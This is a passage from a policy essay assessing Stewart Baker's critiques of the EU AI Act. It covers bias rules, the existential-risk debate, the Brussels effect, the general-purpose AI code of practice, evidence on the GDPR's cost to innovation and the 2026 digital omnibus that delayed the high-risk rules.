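The notes then attribute this, without naming a speaker, to drafters so keen on "screwing American AI companies" that they hit French and German ones by mistake. In 2021, MacCarthy and Propp had made nearly the opposite complaint, that the proposal left Big Tech "virtually unscathed". It did not treat the algorithms behind search, social media or app stores as high-risk. The later duties on models did fall mainly on American companies, because they had built most of the leading models. This may be why the charge seemed plausible by 2023, but it does not prove what the drafters wanted.

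A few days after that episode, Germany, France and Italy set out a joint position favoring codes of conduct over binding rules for foundation models. On the 28 November podcast, Jim Dempsey and Michael Nelson saw this as a repudiation of the Act and a big step towards "light touch" regulation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2023). Baker proposed renaming it the "OBE Act" because it had so often been overtaken by events.

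Dempsey and Nelson read too much into the joint position. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who followed the talks, told Tech Policy Press that the Act came very close to failing over these models, but the December deal still imposed binding rules on them. *Agreement reached on the EU AI Act* (Kristensen, Buckland and colleagues, 2023) warned that the three governments might still seek changes, yet the member states approved the text in February 2024. Baker was right that events had overtaken the original proposal, but lawmakers were able to respond before any of it became law.

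Baker said little about the deal itself. The main items in the notes he posted on 12 December, four days after it was reached, don't mention it. He returned to the subject on 9 January 2024, in notes that describe the Act as "rushed to market in order to beat the competition" and likely to have disastrous consequences. The negotiations had taken 32 months by then. *The EU AI Act*, posted on The Volokh Conspiracy the same day, contains a four-panel cartoon and a short introduction, which says the Act was getting poor reviews from Congress and from Europe's own tech sector but names no provision of the law.

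### Bias and existential risk

Baker was more hostile to rules against bias than to other AI regulation. In late 2022 he called the claim that AI is full of bias "largely phony", and predicted that Amazon would end up building race and gender quotas into its hiring software. He explained why in May 2023, after four American agencies said they could bring bias cases against companies using AI. He could not see how they would do so without treating "any deviation from proportional representation" as discrimination. A week later, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *How worried should we be about "existential" AI risk?*, he called such efforts "an ill-disguised effort to impose quotas". Dempsey and MacCarthy objected, but the notes do not give their arguments.

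These remarks concern American regulators, and Baker did not apply them to the AI Act. The Act sets no quotas. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and to take steps against them. Under EU discrimination law, an employer can often justify a practice that disadvantages one group if the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. If the Ohio software shortlists fewer women, the company would have to explain why, but it would not automatically have broken the law. Baker's worry makes more sense as a point about incentives, since a cautious company may find it cheaper to even out the results than to defend them.

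MacCarthy and Propp thought the bias rules in the 2021 proposal were too weak. The text was "surprisingly thin" on assessing whether a system disadvantaged particular groups, and anything providers wrote down about bias would go only to regulators who asked for it. Most providers would check their own compliance, and no one had to tell job applicants that an algorithm had sorted them. The final Act requires employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, but providers of hiring tools still assess their own compliance.

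Baker was more worried than MacCarthy about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. In May 2023, MacCarthy called such risks a fantasy, while Baker called them "a real concern". (The podcast feed has "a bigger concern".) When they argued again in June, MacCarthy said that a recent warning from AI researchers was a science-fiction distraction from copyright, privacy, fraud and competition. Baker was "utterly flummoxed" by people on the left who thought the danger not worth discussing, and he doubted that the problems MacCarthy listed required new AI laws. He said copyright owners were already suing, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue fraud and monopolies, and the privacy harms were still speculative.

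This makes his hostility to the Act's later additions a little surprising. The rules on systemic risk are the part of the Act closest to his own fear, and the Act's preamble mentions biological weapons and loss of human control. But the Parliament's draft that he attacked in May 2023 did not yet have a separate tier for models with systemic risk. His last known comment, in April 2024, was on a report written for the US State Department. He found its account of the danger more persuasive than its proposals for regulation, and did not say what he would do instead.

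## What happened to the Brussels effect and to European innovation

Later events partly test Baker's prediction that the AI Act would matter less abroad than the GDPR. They are also relevant to his view that European regulation held back the industry it covered. He never laid out an argument for that view, but in 2023 he remarked that the EU had "no AI companies to speak of".

### Forecasts of the Act's influence

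Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung published a detailed forecast, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. They asked when a company that had built a compliant product for Europe would sell the same product elsewhere. The European market would have to be too big for the company to leave, and its rules would have to be stricter than those elsewhere. European regulators would have to be competent enough to write rules that companies could follow. Customers would have to keep buying even if compliance made the product more expensive or less capable. Running two versions would have to cost more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

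The cost of making a separate version for the EU depends on how early in development the two versions have to diverge. A company can add a label to a finished chatbot for Europeans alone, but if it has to change the basic design, it may end up maintaining two systems. Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies were likely to apply EU rules worldwide to medical devices and some software for managing workers, but less likely to do so for credit scoring, because its markets are more regional. They cited an estimate that high-risk products made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market, so even a strong Brussels effect on those products would have reached only a small part of the industry.

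Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* was more doubtful. A medical device manufacturer saves money by running one production line, so it would probably apply the EU's rules to all its products. LinkedIn would probably do the same, since its job-matching algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users. But a firm that builds custom hiring software already makes separate models for different jobs and languages, so Brookings expected it to follow the Act only for its European models. It might keep logs everywhere, because logging is cheap once built, but skip the expensive human oversight outside Europe. Baker and Shenk's add-on argument, about a year later, was much the same, but they made no exception for factories or worldwide platforms.

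It is too early to say who was right about these products. The high-risk duties have not started, so no company has yet been legally required to build a compliant hiring tool for Munich, or had to decide whether to sell the same one in Ohio. Foreign legislation and general-purpose models offer more evidence.

### Laws in other countries

Few governments have copied the Act. In 2025 CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that Peru had passed laws resembling it and that Canada and Brazil had drafted similar ones. But the Canadian bill had lapsed that January, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Brazil's Senate passed its bill in December 2024, but industry lobbying had already weakened it, and it still needed the lower house's approval. Norway was adopting the Act itself, but this is weak evidence of its appeal, because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area and routinely adopts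 most EU single-market law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, borrows the EU's vocabulary of risk and transparency but much less of its compliance and enforcement system. Developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with a ministry and need no outside audit. The largest fine is 30 million won, about 21,000 euros, far below the AI Act's maximum. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that also sorts AI by risk. According to CEPA, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand chose lighter approaches, mostly guidance, voluntary frameworks or existing laws.

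American states have tried parts of the European approach. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 that sets separate duties for developers and deployers, as the EU's does, but postponed it the next year. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025. California's SB 53, signed that September, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The AI Act has overlapping duties for models with systemic risk, but several companies already had such plans, so California may not have taken the idea from Brussels. The federal government has stayed with self-regulation, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House pact on independent audits and internal controls.

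Baker's prediction has held up well as far as legislation goes, though the comparison with the GDPR is a little unfair to the AI Act. The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive, so governments had had more than twenty years to absorb European ideas about privacy by the time it began to apply. They also have a reason to copy the GDPR, because similar rules improve a country's chance of an adequacy decision, and the AI Act offers no such reward. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok also points out that many governments now want their own AI companies and language models, which gives them less reason to import rules that might slow them down.

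### The code of practice

Most of the leading American developers have agreed to a common way of complying with the Act. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, that shows makers of general-purpose models how to meet their duties on documentation, copyright and safety. A company that doesn't sign still has these duties and must prove its compliance by other means, according to the Commission's guidance. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

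Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was down to 21, but it still included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta was not on the list, nor were Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the main Chinese developers. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, had complained of legal uncertainty and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

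The list of signatories counts against Baker's suggestion in February 2024 that AI companies could now ignore Europe's market if regulators pushed too hard. Even Meta, which refused to sign the code, stayed in that market. But the list doesn't show a Brussels effect, because signing is a promise about compliance in the EU and a Brussels effect requires companies to change what they do elsewhere.

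There is little evidence that the Act has changed companies' practices worldwide. In July 2026, OpenAI set out how its safety work matched the Act's code for general-purpose AI (Daws, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, 2026), but it had published its own safety framework in December 2023, before the Act became law. Some influence abroad is almost unavoidable, since Americans use the same models that companies test before release. The threat of penalties may also make such testing harder to drop, now that the rules on models have been enforceable since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Crediting the Act with a worldwide change would require a case where a company did something to satisfy EU regulators that it would otherwise have skipped.

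Companies have held products back from Europe too. In June 2024 Apple delayed its new AI features for European iPhones, blaming the Digital Markets Act, and it released them the following spring. That July, Meta decided to withhold from the EU its next models that handled images as well as text. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its main dispute at the time was over training on Europeans' data under the GDPR. Meta had launched Muse, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its user, in Britain by 24 November 2026, when the ICO, the British data protection regulator, published its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch on 7 December. A gap that short could have many causes. These cases fit Baker's picture of companies that can make Europe wait, but the best-documented delays came from privacy and competition law, and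 none of the cases shows a company leaving because of the AI Act.

### Studies of the GDPR's cost

The evidence that European regulation holds back innovation goes beyond what Baker offered, but most of it concerns the GDPR. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in the EU and the United States between July 2017 and September 2018. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the US, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

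Those are large drops, but the study covers only about four months under the new law, which is too short to tell lost deals from postponed ones. It also assumes that European and American investment would otherwise have moved together. If investors shifted money from European companies to American ones, the comparison counts the same money twice and exaggerates the damage.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how developers enter the market and how users choose apps, they estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they would otherwise have had from apps in the long run, before counting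 any gain in privacy.

The timing is striking, but Google's store is a worldwide market, and it is hard to find a comparison group of apps unaffected by the law. The result also doesn't explain why Europe trails America, since the GDPR applies the same rules to any app offered to Europeans, whether its developer is in California or Berlin.

Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary businesses in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. Compared with similar American firms, European firms cut their stored data by 26% and their data processing by 15%. The researchers calculated that firms behaved as if the GDPR had made data about 20% more expensive. Part of this reduction is intended, since the law requires companies not to keep personal data they don't need. A shop that deletes old customer records uses less storage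 and may be no less inventive. The records also come from only one provider and don't measure new products.

These studies make Baker's suspicion that the GDPR was expensive look reasonable, but their numbers should not be applied to the AI Act, which regulates different things.

### The Draghi report and other explanations

Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, made a similar complaint in *The Future of European Competitiveness*, the report he wrote for the Commission in September 2024. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and criticized both the GDPR and the AI Act as burdens on innovation. Only four of the world's top 50 tech companies were European. A year later he called for a pause on the Act's high-risk rules and repeated the estimate that the GDPR had made data 20% more expensive.

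Regulation was only one of the causes he listed. The EU raised about 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% for the United States. European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which makes data centers more expensive to run. Close to 30% of the billion-dollar start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to America, where they could find more capital and a single large market.

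Anu Bradford, the Columbia law professor who named the Brussels effect, attributes Europe's lag in technology mostly to causes other than digital regulation. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she blames Europe's fragmented digital market, weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and failure to attract foreign talent. Google and Amazon were well ahead of European rivals long before the GDPR took effect in 2018, and Japan, which has regulated AI lightly, also has no company on the scale of OpenAI. Both facts support her argument.

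This is a good answer to the claim that repealing the GDPR would give Europe its own Google, but a weaker one to the claim that regulation makes a bad position worse. The two explanations also overlap, because Draghi objected partly to national authorities interpreting the GDPR differently, which itself fragments the market.

### Europe's AI companies

Baker's phrase "no AI companies to speak of" was an exaggeration even in 2023. Germany already had DeepL, which makes translation software, and Aleph Alpha, which built language models. Three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris that April, and it raised 105 million euros within about two months. In September 2025, investors led by ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chip-making equipment, valued it at 11.7 billion euros. Black Forest Labs, a German company that builds image-generating models, reached a valuation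 of 3.25 billion dollars that December.

Baker had a point about scale. In the same month as Mistral's deal, the American company Anthropic raised $13 billion in a single round at a valuation of $183 billion. That round was nearly as large as Mistral's entire valuation. Aleph Alpha had moved away in 2024 from competing to build large models.

Mistral, which developed under European law, is the obvious company to cite against Baker. But The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reported that Mistral was among the European companies that asked the EU in 2025 to delay the AI Act for two years. The Commission declined the request.

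### The digital omnibus

A few months later the Commission itself proposed a delay. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on 19 November, was part of a larger package to simplify EU digital law. The Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amendments came into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. That was six days before many of the high-risk duties would have started.

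The deadline for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools is now 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers also made some lasting cuts. They removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, leaving the Commission to write AI safety requirements under the separate machinery law. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a feature meant only for convenience no longer makes a product high-risk. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must take measures to help them learn. Lawmakers also simplified the paperwork for smaller companies.

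The amendments also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They left the duties on general-purpose models in place. The EU postponed the high-risk rules and began enforcing the ones on models, which is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from Baker's criticism, since he objected mainly to the rules added after ChatGPT.

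Officials mostly gave practical reasons for the delay. The Act sets broad goals, such as accuracy, and relies on technical standards to show companies how to meet them. The standards and the national authorities were both late, and this made the compliance burden "heavier than expected", according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The text adopted by the Council of the EU (2026) also mentions late guidance and the risk of much higher costs if the original date had stood. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a Brussels effect partly because of the EU's skill at regulating, and these admissions weaken that reason.

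Officials also cited competitiveness. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council, called the amendments a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union", and the announcement, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), traces the simplification program partly to Draghi's report. On this point officials had moved closer to Baker. His complaint in January 2024 that the Act was "rushed to market" also looks stronger now, since lawmakers had fixed a starting date before the standards existed. But officials do not accept in any of these explanations that the Act was a mistake, or that its drafters were targeting American companies.

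Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thought the Act demanded too much of high-risk systems and called the amendments "more cosmetic than real". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) told companies that the amendments did not suspend the Act or deregulate AI wholesale.

The delay shows that the EU could not carry out its law on time, but it is poor evidence that the law reduced innovation, because the postponed duties have never applied. Any harm they have done so far would have to come from companies spending money to prepare for them or avoiding Europe in advance. The other half of the package covers data and privacy, where Baker's quarrel with Europe began, and was still in the legislative process in July 2026.
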